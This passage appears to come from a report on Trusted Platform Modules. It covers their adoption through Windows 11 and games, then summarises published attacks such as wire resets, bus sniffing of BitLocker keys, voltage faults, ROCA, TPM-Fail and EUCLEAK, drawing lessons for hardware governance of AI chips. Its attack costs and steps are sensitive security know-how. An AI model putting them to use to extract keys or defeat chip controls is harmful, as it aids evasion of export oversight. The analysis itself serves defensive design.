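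Meanwhile the international specification accommodated China by adding SM2 encryption. Microsoft hoped that TPM 2.0 would reduce the need for computer makers to build special configurations for certain countries. Even so, when Microsoft made the TPM compulsory in Windows 11, it allowed manufacturers to ship "special purpose" systems without an active TPM, with its approval. Tom's Hardware guessed in *Windows 11 to Ship Without TPM Requirement for 'Special Purpose' Systems* that this was for countries such as China, which already had its own government edition of Windows 10.

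China has its algorithms in the international specification but has also kept a separate national specification for its own module. *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), a revised standard in the same family, still refers to that module.

### Microsoft makes the TPM compulsory

Microsoft's rule for new PCs took effect on 28 July 2016, later than the Germans had expected. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quotes the original announcement, which covered "all shipping devices" for Windows 10. Microsoft's current wording is narrower and applies to new models and major hardware updates of old ones, which must have TPM 2.0 switched on by default. Servers and small embedded devices were mostly exempt, and nobody had to add a TPM to a PC already in use.

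Microsoft enforced the rule through its Windows hardware certification programme, which tests whether a computer is compatible with Windows and is separate from Common Criteria. PC makers had little choice but to take part, because nearly all of them sold computers with Windows. More than ten years of voluntary adoption had made TPMs common in business PCs but not in consumer ones. Microsoft's requirement brought them to consumer PCs as well.

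The condition was easy to accept because the announcement allowed the TPM to be "discrete or firmware". When TPM chips cost about $5 each, a company selling ten million PCs a year would have spent $50 million on them. A firmware TPM runs inside a processor that the company has to buy anyway, so it requires no extra part. It also suits thin tablets, where Microsoft considered a separate chip awkward because of its size and power consumption.

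The Windows requirement put a TPM in nearly every new PC, but many of these TPMs were uncertified, because Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs still lacked certification in 2023. Microsoft notes that governments and regulated companies may insist on certified parts, and leaves it to them to ask their supplier.

On 25 June 2021, Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* explained why Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0 even on PCs that people already owned. It argued that PCs needed a hardware root of trust against threats ranging from ransomware to hostile states. It cited a Microsoft survey in which 83 percent of businesses had experienced a firmware attack, and claimed that the company's "secured-core" PCs were twice as resistant to malware. The survey shows that firmware attacks are common, but a TPM only records altered firmware. The malware figure describes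 a bundle of protections that includes the TPM.

Microsoft's documentation at first distinguished a "hard floor", below which Windows 11 would not install, from a "soft floor", below which installing it was possible but not advised. *Microsoft corrects its Windows 11 minimum PC requirements, and makes us sad* reported that Microsoft removed both terms within days and stated that PCs below the requirements could not be upgraded.

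Most modern PCs met the TPM requirement through firmware, according to TechPowerUp (2021), though many owners had to switch it on. Scalpers were already interested in the add-on modules for PCs without firmware support.

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Owners of PCs that did not qualify for Windows 11 had to buy a new PC, enrol for a limited period of extra updates, change to another operating system or go without security fixes. Windows 11 requires a fairly recent processor as well as a TPM. Microsoft's 2016 rule required TPM 2.0 in PC models launched late that year, but these models usually did not qualify for Windows 11 because their processors were too old for Microsoft's list.

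### Games that ask for a TPM

The most visible new use of the TPM came from computer games. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, both released in late 2025, require a PC with TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot enabled. Some cheating programs load before Windows finishes starting, which lets them hide from anti-cheat software. Secure Boot is meant to block unapproved bootloaders, but the publisher still has to verify that it was on. A cheat that controls Windows can make it report this falsely, but the TPM's signed record of the boot is much harder to falsify.

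Windows 11 came with support for Azure Attestation, a Microsoft cloud service that checks such reports. Microsoft introduced it for companies that want to keep unhealthy PCs away from their data. *Trusted Platform Module*, a 2026 Hamburg thesis, puts anti-cheat in the same category. Games are probably the first case where many people have had to turn on a TPM for a stranger's benefit. They also resemble Schoen's example of a well-meant lockout, the online game Netrek.

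Neither game runs on Linux, because the publishers' anti-cheat software works only on Windows. It would exclude Linux players even if the games did not require a TPM. A TPM can attest to a Linux system just as well as to Windows, but the publisher would have to decide which of the many Linux versions to accept, and there are too few Linux players to make that worth the effort. Schoen expected banks to reason the same way.

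### How the critics' predictions turned out

| Prediction from 2002–2004 | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2008, turning the chip off would have intolerable consequences (Anderson) | Wrong by well over a decade. It now costs the owner Windows 11 support and some games |
| Protected documents would make it too expensive to leave Microsoft Office (Anderson) | Did not happen through the TPM |
| The hardware would lead to censorship (Anderson; Weis and Bogk) | Did not happen through the TPM |
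| Services would turn away people who ran unapproved software (Schoen) | Happened in games and, by other means, on phones. Ordinary websites do not check |
| Publishers would change the terms once people depended on them (Stallman) | Happened. The TPM was off by default in 2003, on by default in 2016 and required in 2021 |
| An American president could turn off China's PCs (Anderson) | No known case |

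The critics were largely wrong about what the TPM would be used for. They expected film studios and Microsoft's Office business to drive its adoption, and neither did. This was mainly because Palladium's isolation never shipped and, for years, hardly any TPMs had a certified endorsement key. Microsoft mostly used the TPM to protect disks and sign-in credentials, which owners also want to protect.

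The critics were more accurate about who would decide whether attestation was used. Supporters had replied to Schoen that it was voluntary, and formally it still is. Nobody has to buy *Battlefield 6*, and a PC without a TPM still runs Linux. But Microsoft dropped the 2003 opt-in promise once it had a reason to. Owners were hurt most by something the critics had not stressed, which was that working computers stopped getting free security updates, partly because they did not meet a security requirement.

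### Who would create the demand for AI chips

Certification did not create the market for TPMs. The Pentagon dropped its plan to require certified ones, and Microsoft accepted uncertified firmware. A government could similarly create a first market for AI chips with a location check by requiring its own agencies to buy only those chips. It would have to write the security grade into the purchasing rule from the start, because suppliers tend to choose the cheapest design that meets the rule.

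Nvidia is closest to Microsoft's position because most AI developers write their programs for its software, and it could block that software from running on chips whose governance features are switched off. But Microsoft imposed the TPM on other companies' hardware, which made its own product more secure. Nvidia would be burdening its own chips to serve an export authority, so someone else would have to give it a reason to act.

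The TPM's long dormancy is encouraging for governments and ought to worry buyers. If AI chips ship with an inactive location check, an authority that needs it later doesn't have to wait for new hardware. There is less time to turn it on than there was with the TPM, though. Fourteen years passed between the Pentagon's order and the Windows 11 requirement, and most AI chips will be obsolete long before they are that old. A foreign buyer who is told the check will stay off can point to what happened to the same promise about the TPM. The buyer might reasonably ask for a guarantee that the manufacturer can't withdraw alone, such as firmware that accepts changes only with signatures from several parties.

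An allied government might refuse too, because Germany's 2012 conditions would not allow a public body to run its computers under an operating licence that a foreign authority could decline to renew. The BSI feared that someone's mistake could leave a machine unable to start, and this concern applies even more directly to a chip that is designed to stop working.

China was able to replace the TPM with its own module and keep buying Intel processors, because the TPM was a separate, cheap part with a narrow job. Avoiding a governance feature built into an AI chip would be more expensive, because China would have to replace the whole chip. The feature would therefore remain effective only as long as Chinese buyers preferred American chips with it to domestic chips without it.

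## 2007–2026: Physical attacks on TPMs

A Common Criteria certificate for a TPM covers the chip. The laboratory does not examine the power, the restart signal or the message-carrying wires that the surrounding computer supplies. Since 2007, researchers have defeated TPMs without getting inside the chip, by restarting them and by intercepting messages on their wires. They have also extracted secrets from the silicon, once with a microscope and once by disturbing a processor's power supply.

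### Restarting the TPM without the computer

The toy boot sequence assumed that the registers return to 00 only when the whole machine restarts. In most PCs of the mid-2000s, the TPM was a separate chip on the Low Pin Count bus, a set of wires it shared with the firmware chip and older devices such as the keyboard. One of those wires carried the restart signal. In 2007 Bernhard Kauer, of the Technical University of Dresden, showed that someone who could reach this wire could restart the TPM while the computer kept running.

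The TPM then accepts measurements as it would when the machine starts, and it cannot identify their sender. In the toy example, the altered bootloader left the register at 72. Restarting the TPM resets the register to 00, and the attacker can then send the genuine measurements 41, 17 and 63. These bring the register to 18, so the TPM will sign a report of a healthy boot and release the disk key, although the altered bootloader is still in place.

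In *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Sparks (2007) reproduced the reset on an IBM desktop. His supervisor, Smith (2007), told a cryptography mailing list in *TPM hacking* that a three-inch piece of wire was enough. The attacker also needs a copy of the measurements from a genuine boot. According to Sparks, Klaus Kursawe and colleagues had shown in 2005 how to record them with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Sparks did not run the whole attack. He showed that the TPM would accept a restart and then whatever measurements he sent, and argued that the rest followed from Kursawe's work. The argument is sound, because a TPM can't distinguish a replayed measurement from a new one.

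The TPM in Sparks's machine followed version 1.1b. Safford had said in 2002 that the evaluation target for such chips did not include physical tampering. A year after the attack, the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific Trusted Platform Module* (2008) required TPM 1.2 chips to resist physical tampering by hostile users. But it also listed a TPM reset as a legitimate way to clear the registers and left the rest of the computer to supply the measurements, so a TPM that succumbed to the reset attack was still working as specified.

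Kauer proposed a defence using an AMD processor instruction that starts a fresh chain of measurements and marks it with a signal ordinary software can't send. Sparks objected that someone with access to the wires could fake this signal too. He began building a circuit board to prove it, but ran out of time. He suggested protecting existing computers with good locks and epoxy over the exposed wires, and building new ones with the TPM in the same piece of silicon as the processor or the firmware.

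*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated how to reset and forge the registers without the wire used in earlier attacks, by exploiting how computers manage power during sleep. One of its two attacks relied on a design flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification, so a manufacturer could have followed the specification correctly and still sold a vulnerable chip.

An AI chip that counts its own operations could have the same weakness. If the count returns to zero whenever the security module restarts, the owner can erase it by restarting the module. The count should therefore be stored in permanent memory, like the TPM's counter that can only go up, and the processor should stop whenever the module restarts but the processor does not.

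### Opening the chip

Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US military security specialist, ran Flylogic, which analysed chip security. On 2 February 2010, he told the Black Hat security conference in Washington that he had broken into a chip from the Infineon family that included the company's TPM. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), he used an electron microscope to work at nanometre scale and Adobe Photoshop to plan the attack. He then read unencrypted code from the chip's internal data bus.

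The attack works because a chip has to handle data in readable form somewhere to compute with it. Even if the manufacturer encrypts the memory and covers the circuits with protective layers, someone who reaches the right internal wires can read the data they carry. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* reported that Tarnovsky dissolved the chip's outer layer, that the microscope retailed for about $70,000, and that the work took six months. The chip was also used in satellite television equipment and games consoles, so the method could have been worth money to people with no interest in PCs.

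Infineon did not deny that the attack was possible. *Hardware TPM Hacked*, a post by BiggerIsBetter on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes a news report in which the company said it had known about this type of attack when it tested its chips. Infineon added that independent tests had found the attack required so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users.

Of the attacks here, Tarnovsky's comes closest to contradicting what the 2008 profile claimed, since it is physical tampering by a hostile user. But his success doesn't show that a laboratory made a mistake. An evaluation tests the profile's requirement only against an attacker of stated ability, even though the requirement sounds absolute, and Tarnovsky's six months is twice as long as ENISA expects an evaluator to spend attacking a product.

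Infineon's reply was reasonable reassurance for laptop owners. IEEE Spectrum cited the Trusted Computing Group's figure of some 100 million TPMs sold in 2007 alone, and pointed out how much effort Tarnovsky had needed to break one. Few thieves would spend six months and $70,000 to get into a stranger's disk. But if a smuggled AI chip is worth $25,000, the value of three chips would cover the cost of the microscope.

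AI chip makers can afford stronger protection than the TPM's designers could. Sparks attributed the TPM's modest physical security to the need to keep it cheap. He contrasted it with the IBM 4758, an earlier security processor that offered many of the same functions and met level 4 of FIPS 140-1 but cost too much for most of the TPM's uses. A $50 security module would be too expensive for a $500 laptop but would add only 0.2 per cent to the price of a $25,000 accelerator.

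### Listening to the wires

BitLocker encrypts a disk with one key, encrypts that key with a volume master key, and seals the master key with the TPM. With the default settings, the owner types nothing before Windows starts. The TPM checks that its registers hold the expected values and sends the master key to the processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key crosses the motherboard unencrypted. A thief can switch the laptop on, let it start normally and record the key as it passes, without altering the software or guessing a password.

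Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes how the company's researcher Denis Andzakovic did this on an HP laptop with an Infineon TPM 1.2 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with an Infineon TPM 2.0. For the Surface, he used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, on a board that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars. The hardest part was opening the Surface, which wrecked its already faulty screen. Once he had the key, he could decrypt a copy of the disk.

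*TPM sniffing* (Dewaele and Oberson, 2021) reproduced the result and showed that an attacker could write to the disk as well as read it. Henri Nurmi extended it to the SPI bus, a different connection for which there had been no public research on reading TPM messages. A widely reported demonstration in 2024 used a cheap microcontroller, a small self-contained computer on a chip.

An attacker can also alter the messages, as NCC Group did with a device called TPM Genie. Many TPM drivers, the programs a computer uses to communicate with its TPM, had flaws that let a false reply corrupt the computer's memory. The drivers' programmers had apparently not expected hostile replies.

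The 2008 protection profile lists interception as a threat and requires the TPM to offer sessions that keep the contents of commands confidential. The Trusted Computing Group kept the threat in the December 2025 profile. TPM 2.0 chips can also encrypt sensitive parts of their messages, but Pulse Security found that Windows did not set this up. A laboratory could correctly certify that encrypted sessions worked, and the disk key would still cross the motherboard unencrypted because Windows did not use them.

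Microsoft told Pulse Security that there was "nothing new or novel" in the attack, which applied to all discrete TPMs. The default BitLocker settings were not meant to prevent it, and Microsoft said it had advised concerned customers since 2008 to require something extra from the user before Windows starts. Those defaults are defensible for most laptops, but the equivalent on an AI chip would be a certified security module whose reports the surrounding software sent without protection. An export authority would therefore need an evaluation of that software and the connection as well as the module.

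### PINs, encrypted sessions and Pluton

The extra step that Microsoft and Pulse Security recommend is usually a PIN. The TPM releases the master key only after the user enters it, so a thief who doesn't know the PIN can't record the key. The TPM also limits guessing. After 32 wrong attempts, Windows allows only one attempt every ten minutes. A PIN protects a stolen laptop well but wouldn't help enforce export controls, because an AI chip's owner would know it.

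Encrypted sessions are more relevant. The processor and the TPM establish a temporary key and use it to protect their messages. The processor must verify that it is communicating with the real TPM, because a device between them could otherwise establish a separate key with each and read everything. In response to research on such devices, Dell says the discrete TPMs in its commercial computers carry an endorsement key from the factory, which can support encryption on the bus.

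Encryption prevents eavesdropping, but it does not let the TPM verify who is requesting the key. An attacker who can restart the TPM and replay the measurements from a genuine boot could open a new encrypted session and request the disk key. Sparks had suggested in 2007 that the TPM should be able to verify that its first measurements came from the computer's firmware, which the specification did not then allow. Pulse Security also expected that it would still be possible to extract keys after Windows turned encryption on. *Not Discrete Enough* (2025), a presentation at a workshop on security experiments, calls discrete TPMs inherently insecure for recording a computer's boot.

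Firmware TPMs from Intel and AMD and Microsoft's Pluton are inside the processor, so they have no exposed wires to tap. Microsoft acknowledged to Pulse Security that some firmware TPMs resist interception, but added that an attacker could attack the computer's memory instead. Dell accepts that building the TPM into the processor is a valid option, but says that firmware TPMs have other security trade-offs, and it has kept discrete TPMs in its business computers.

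Unlike an ordinary firmware TPM, Pluton has its own hardware inside the processor, which should help against malicious software elsewhere on the chip. But the processor still gets its power from the motherboard, and an attacker who has opened the computer can interfere with that supply. Svenda and colleagues had found no certificate for Pluton by 2023, so outsiders had little basis for judging how well it would resist attack.

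### Voltage faults against AMD's firmware TPM

Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, showed what such interference can do to a firmware TPM. AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main one. The security processor starts first, and its permanent built-in code checks that AMD has approved the next piece of firmware. The check ends by comparing a key's hash with a stored value. If the supply voltage drops briefly at exactly the right moment, the comparison goes wrong, and the processor accepts an attacker's key instead of AMD's and runs the attacker's firmware. Researchers had already published this attack on AMD's server processors, and Jacob and colleagues adapted it to laptops and desktops.

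They used it to extract a 128-bit secret, different in every processor, that protects the TPM's stored data. That data is on an ordinary memory chip on the motherboard, so anyone with the secret can decrypt a copy. This gave them the TPM's complete internal state, and they could open anything it had sealed, regardless of what the registers held or what password the owner had set.

The parts cost about $195, including $120 for test probes with spring-loaded pins. With practice, the researchers could complete the attack on a new device in two to three hours. About half an hour of that was manual adjustment, which they thought they could automate, and much of the rest was a machine repeating the attempt until it succeeded. Once they had a processor's secret, they could repeat the extraction in about 15 minutes without causing another fault. They tested the full attack on three processors from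 two generations, Zen 2 and Zen 3.

AMD could not fix the processors it had already sold, because the weakness was in the hardware and in code that nobody can change after manufacture. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next generation of processors at the earliest. They noted that Intel had started to add circuits that detect such faults to its equivalent component.

A PIN still offered some protection, depending on the disk-encryption program. BitLocker uses the PIN to encrypt the master key before sealing it, so an attacker who has defeated the TPM must still guess the PIN. But he can now guess on his own computer, at about 1,000 attempts a second, with no TPM to slow him down. Jacob and colleagues estimated the time to find PINs and passwords of the kind people usually choose:

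| PIN or password | Firmware TPM already broken | Discrete TPM still intact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | Half a second | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

The Linux program systemd-cryptenroll relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN, so the PIN added no protection once an attacker had broken the TPM. The researchers suggested a fix to the program's developers.

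They concluded that a firmware TPM was better than a discrete one for a disk with no PIN, since the voltage attack is harder than listening to a discrete TPM's wires. For most other purposes they preferred a discrete TPM, because they knew of no one who had extracted a discrete TPM's full state. Tarnovsky's demonstration casts some doubt on that, but his attack took six months and a $70,000 microscope, while the voltage attack on firmware TPMs takes an afternoon and $200 of parts.

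Svenda and colleagues had found no certificates for AMD's firmware TPMs, so this attack did not call any TPM certificate into question. A laboratory that knew of the attack would probably have refused to certify them. On ENISA's smart-card scale, developing the attack scores at most 6 points for time, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Repeating it on another device scores 3 for taking less than a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and at most 4 for equipment. The total is at most 23, below the 25 that the TPM profile requires. This is only a rough score, but it suggests that the profile's grade usefully separates the two kinds of TPM.

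For a governance feature, losing the TPM's full state is worse than losing a disk key. A thief who records a disk key from the wires can read one disk, but the TPM's identity key stays in the chip. An owner who extracts an AI chip's identity key can defeat a location check by leaving a copy of the key in the licensed city.

### The cost of breaking 10,000 AI chips

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 AI chips, each with its own secret, and an attack takes three hours per chip. Attacking them all would take 30,000 hours, or about two months with twenty workbenches running day and night. Paying someone $50 an hour to attend each workbench throughout would cost $1.5 million, or $150 per chip. The twenty workbenches would add only $4,000 if each cost as little as the one used to attack AMD's processors.

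Now suppose that all the chips share one secret, and that an expert extracts it once, which takes six months, or about 1,000 working hours.

| Chips to unlock | Separate secrets, 3 hours each | One shared secret, 1,000 hours once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

For a buyer with more than 333 chips, extracting one shared secret takes less time than extracting a separate secret from each chip, even though breaking the first chip takes more than 300 times as long. If the manufacturer made the chip three times harder to break, the buyer would need an extra 2,000 hours to extract the shared secret. Giving each of the 10,000 chips its own secret would add 29,000 hours, even if each secret took only three hours to extract. An expert who has extracted a shared secret can also sell it to other smugglers,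 and the authority can't cancel it without locking out every honest owner. If each chip has its own secret, the authority can cancel only the stolen ones.

Separate keys are not enough by themselves. At $150 per chip, the attack costs 0.6 per cent of the value of a $25,000 accelerator, which a determined buyer would pay. If the manufacturer made the attack take thirty hours instead of three, it would still cost only 6 per cent. It is difficult to make the attack too expensive to be worthwhile, so the authority also needs a good chance of detecting it.

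Microsoft's advice on BitLocker distinguishes an opportunistic thief from a targeted attacker who has plenty of time and will open the case and solder. A data-centre owner is in a stronger position than either. The thief has one laptop, and if he damages the TPM he may lose the data he wanted. An owner with 10,000 identical chips can ruin fifty while learning the attack and lose only 0.5 per cent of them. He controls the chips' power supply, cooling and network connection, and his staff are allowed to handle them. If each chip is out of service for three hours, he loses about 0.01 per cent of its three-year working life.

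An attacker can't easily hide work on thousands of chips from an inspector. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the housing, helps the inspector detect it. The seal would have to cover the connections and the power supply as well as the chip. The attack on AMD's processors used spring-loaded probes that required no soldering, so a seal on the chip alone might not reveal it.

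An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If the owner has opened 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 have been opened, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. Inspectors can also catch an owner who has copied the keys and shipped the chips abroad, because the chips will be missing.

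## 2017–2026: Flaws that certification did not catch

The physical attacks on TPMs worked through their wires, power supply or silicon. From 2017, researchers also found serious flaws in certified TPMs' cryptographic code, which laboratories are supposed to examine. An attacker could exploit the first flaw with only a public key and enough computing time.

### ROCA: Infineon's shortcut to prime numbers

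An RSA key pair depends on two large prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can split the product into the two primes can calculate the private key. This is practically impossible if the primes are long and random. But finding random primes means testing many candidates, which is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software library built its candidates with a formula. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the formula in 2017 from the statistics of a large number of keys, without seeing the library's code:

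prime = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first few dozen primes, or more for longer keys, and is the same for every key of a given length. Only k and a are random. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits, but k and a together have only 99 bits.

A small example shows how the formula makes keys recognisable. Let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a prime from the formula can leave only 12, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat after 12 steps. The primes 227 and 257, for example, leave 17 and 47. Their product, 58,339, leaves 169, which is also one of the 12, because the product of two powers of 65537 is another power of 65537. A quarter of ordinary keys would pass this test by chance. For real 512-bit keys the chance is about 1 in 10^46, so anyone can recognise an Infineon key from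 its public half in microseconds.

To find the primes, the attacker guesses the remainder that one of them leaves. A method published by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can then calculate the rest of the prime, provided the attacker already knows about half of its bits. M supplies far more than half, so Nemec and colleagues replaced it with one of its divisors, which leaves fewer remainders to try. In the toy example, using 30 instead of 210 reduces the 12 guesses to 4. Each guess then tells the attacker less about the prime, so he has to find the best compromise for each key length. The researchers called the attack ROCA, after the title of their paper, and estimated the worst-case cost:

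| RSA key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10^9 years | Out of reach |

On average the attack takes half as long. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand cores could break any 2,048-bit key in less than two months. A longer key isn't always safer, because the library changed M only at certain key lengths. For example, a 1,280-bit key is harder to break than a 2,048-bit one.

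TPM 1.2 chips supported only 2,048-bit RSA keys, so their owners could not switch to a safe length. Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models and found that about 24 per cent had TPMs that produced vulnerable keys. An attacker who broke a TPM's attestation key could forge its reports, and one who broke its main storage key could open data the TPM had sealed. The researchers expected that breaking the storage key would defeat BitLocker even when it required a PIN, but they did not test this.

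They also warned that an attacker who broke the endorsement key could pass off a key they made themselves as one from a genuine TPM. Svenda and colleagues later examined two endorsement keys from affected Infineon TPMs, and neither had the pattern. Infineon had made the keys on other equipment and loaded them into the chips at the factory. Manufacturers do this because a chip sometimes takes minutes to find suitable primes, which holds up the rest of the batch. The practice gives thieves another place to steal keys, but here it seems to have protected the TPM's identity.

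Estonia used the library in its identity cards. Nemec and colleagues checked the keys of about 10 per cent of Estonian citizens, using a public directory. More than half of the ordinary cards were vulnerable, as were all the cards for e-residents, foreigners who use Estonia's online services. An attacker could have calculated a vulnerable card's private key from the public key in the directory for at most $40,305, and then signed documents in the cardholder's name. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017, eighteen days after the public announcement, and replaced their certificates, according to *ROCA* (2017), an article on the personal blog anarc.at.

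The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. Some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, a higher level than TPMs usually get, and some had passed FIPS 140-2. Infineon replied in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that the BSI had certified the function, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. It credited the discovery to "advanced mathematical methods".

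### TPM-Fail: signatures that finish too soon

TPM 2.0 also supports elliptic-curve signatures, which have a different weak point. For each signature, the TPM picks a new random number k, which must stay secret. It then publishes two numbers, r and s, which it calculates from k, the private key d and the hash h of the message. They satisfy

k = (r/s) × d + h/s (mod n)

where n is a fixed prime, usually with 256 bits. ("Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts.) Anyone who reads the signature knows r, s and h, so a single leaked k reveals d. Knowing part of k reveals something about d too.

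To calculate r, the TPM multiplies a point on the curve by k, working through the binary digits of k from left to right. If the program skips leading zeros, a k that has them takes less time. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020), in *TPM-FAIL*, found this fault in Intel's firmware TPM and in a discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics. The STMicroelectronics chip handled one digit at a time, and each leading zero saved about 200,000 cycles of the computer's processor. Intel's firmware handled four digits at a time, so its signing times fell into separate clusters for no zeros, four zeros, eight zeros and so on.

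A small example shows how such hints add up. If n is 101, k has at most seven binary digits. The attacker keeps only the fastest signatures, in which k begins with three zeros and is therefore less than 16. He then looks for a private key that would make k less than 16 in all of them.

| Signature | r/s | h/s | Private keys still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 20 | 15 of the 100 |
| Second | 9 | 80 | 37 and 59 |
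| Third | 31 | 70 | 37 |

With 37 as the key, the first signature gives 5 × 37 + 20 = 205, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. With 59 as the key, the third signature gives 81, which is too large.

A real private key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to list. The attacker instead uses the known numbers from the signatures to define a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with roughly as many dimensions as there are signatures. One point has the actual values of k among its coordinates, and another of its coordinates gives d. Because the values of k are all unusually small, this point is unusually close to the centre, and standard algorithms can search for such points.

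Moghimi and colleagues recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM in 92 per cent of attempts, using 78 signatures whose k began with four zero bits. About one signature in sixteen has such a k, so they needed 1,248 signatures in all. The paper reports the time as under two minutes in its summary and four minutes in its detailed results. Recovering the key from the STMicroelectronics chip took about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes.

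The researchers made these measurements with full control of the computer, but an ordinary program without special rights could also break Intel's TPM, using about 15,000 signatures collected in 18 minutes. They then attacked an Intel TPM from another computer on the same local network. The TPM proved the identity of a VPN server, which lets people connect securely to a private network. The researchers repeatedly began to log in, timed the server's signed reply and disconnected. After about 45,000 attempts, which took a little over five hours, they had the server's key and could have impersonated it. Irregular delays on a busier network would make the attack harder.

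Intel's firmware TPM had no certificate, so its flaw did not call certification into question. The STMicroelectronics chip, however, had passed FIPS 140-2 at level 2 and Common Criteria at EAL4+, under a protection profile that explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks. When Tarnovsky opened an Infineon chip in 2010, the laboratory could offer the excuse that he had needed six months of work with an electron microscope. STMicroelectronics had no such excuse, because software could detect its chip's flaw in an afternoon.

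### TPMScan: nine signatures

Svenda and colleagues spent seven years collecting data from TPMs, mostly from volunteers' computers and machines at their university. They tested 45 of the 78 firmware versions in their sample for faults in elliptic-curve signatures, using at least 1,000 signatures for each supported combination of algorithm and curve.

In some older Intel versions, the last 32 binary digits of k were the same in every signature. An attacker does not have to measure anything to learn them, and the lattice method works with known digits at the end of k as well as at the front. He needs slightly more than 256 known digits altogether, since that is the length of the private key:

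| Known digits of k | Useful signatures | Known digits in total | Signatures the TPM must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (timing) | 78 | 312 | About 1,250 |
| 8 (timing) | 35 | 280 | About 9,000 |
| 12 (timing) | 23 | 276 | About 94,000 |
| 32 (fixed by Intel's firmware) | 9 | 288 | 9 |

A firmware update cannot protect a key that has already made nine such signatures, because anyone who kept them can still calculate the key years later. Later Intel firmware did not have the fault, but Intel had never announced the fault. Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had fixed it quietly or removed it by accident while changing other code.

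The researchers also found smaller faults in certified chips. In one Nuvoton version, which ANSSI had certified in 2020, k always began with a 1 in one type of signature. That reveals too little to find the key, but the researchers thought the evaluation should have caught it. The same version produced anonymous-attestation signatures that did not match any published revision of the specification. Other Nuvoton versions leaked timing information in some signature types, although their code for the most common type ran in constant time, which suggests that someone had protected the code for that type but not for the ones that leaked.

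Vendors' security notices often omitted affected versions or algorithms, so an owner could read one and wrongly conclude that their TPM was safe. Researchers also detected changes that vendors had not explained. Intel, for example, altered how it generated RSA primes more than once and then apparently went back to the original method.

Outsiders can learn even less about TPMs built into a processor. The researchers tested two that used Microsoft's Pluton hardware, one with AMD's firmware and one with Microsoft's. The one with AMD's firmware was slower at almost every operation, yet it generated RSA keys about five times as fast. The researchers suspected that it generated these keys outside the protected hardware, where other parts of the processor might see them. They could have checked this on a discrete TPM by monitoring its wires, but Pluton has no exposed wires.

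### EUCLEAK: fourteen years in Infineon's library

*ROCA* (2017), a page by CRoCS, the research group that discovered the ROCA vulnerability, suggested that owners of affected chips could switch from RSA to elliptic curves. The group had found no fault in how Infineon's library generated elliptic-curve keys, but the library had a flaw in how it signed with them.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) traced the flaw to the step that calculates 1/k, for which the library used Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm makes a series of divisions whose number and size depend on the input. When n is 101, for example, inverting 50 takes two divisions and inverting 62 takes seven. Someone who can time each division can work backwards to the input.

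Infineon had anticipated this danger and multiplied k by a random number before inverting it, so an attacker would recover only the product. But Roche found that the random number had just 32 bits. That allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all and find k.

The attacker needs physical access to measure the chip's electromagnetic radiation with a small probe held close to it. A few minutes of measurement are enough. Finding the key then took Roche about 24 hours of computing, which he thought he could reduce to less than one hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For one target he used an oscilloscope that added €30,000 to the cost, though he was confident that a cheaper one would have worked.

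Roche extracted keys from a smart card and from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. He found the same leak in an Infineon TPM but did not go on to extract a key from it. He estimated that the flaw had existed for 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. By the same rough scoring used for the voltage attack on AMD's processors, EUCLEAK scores at most 23 points on ENISA's scale, two fewer than a TPM needs to pass.

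Moghimi and colleagues probably saw the effect of the same divisions in 2019, when they noticed that the signing time of an Infineon TPM varied. The variation did not follow the leading zeros of k, and they could not exploit it.

### Errors in the published code

Infineon's library was secret, but the Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code for TPM 2.0, and several manufacturers base their firmware on it. In early 2023, researchers at the French security company Quarkslab disclosed two errors in how this code handled encrypted commands. A malformed command could make the TPM read or write two bytes beyond the memory set aside for the command. Writing there could crash the TPM or corrupt its data. In June 2025, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed that a signing function in the code did not check whether the requested signing method suited the key. A program could use this error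 to make the TPM read beyond its allotted memory and possibly reveal what was stored there.

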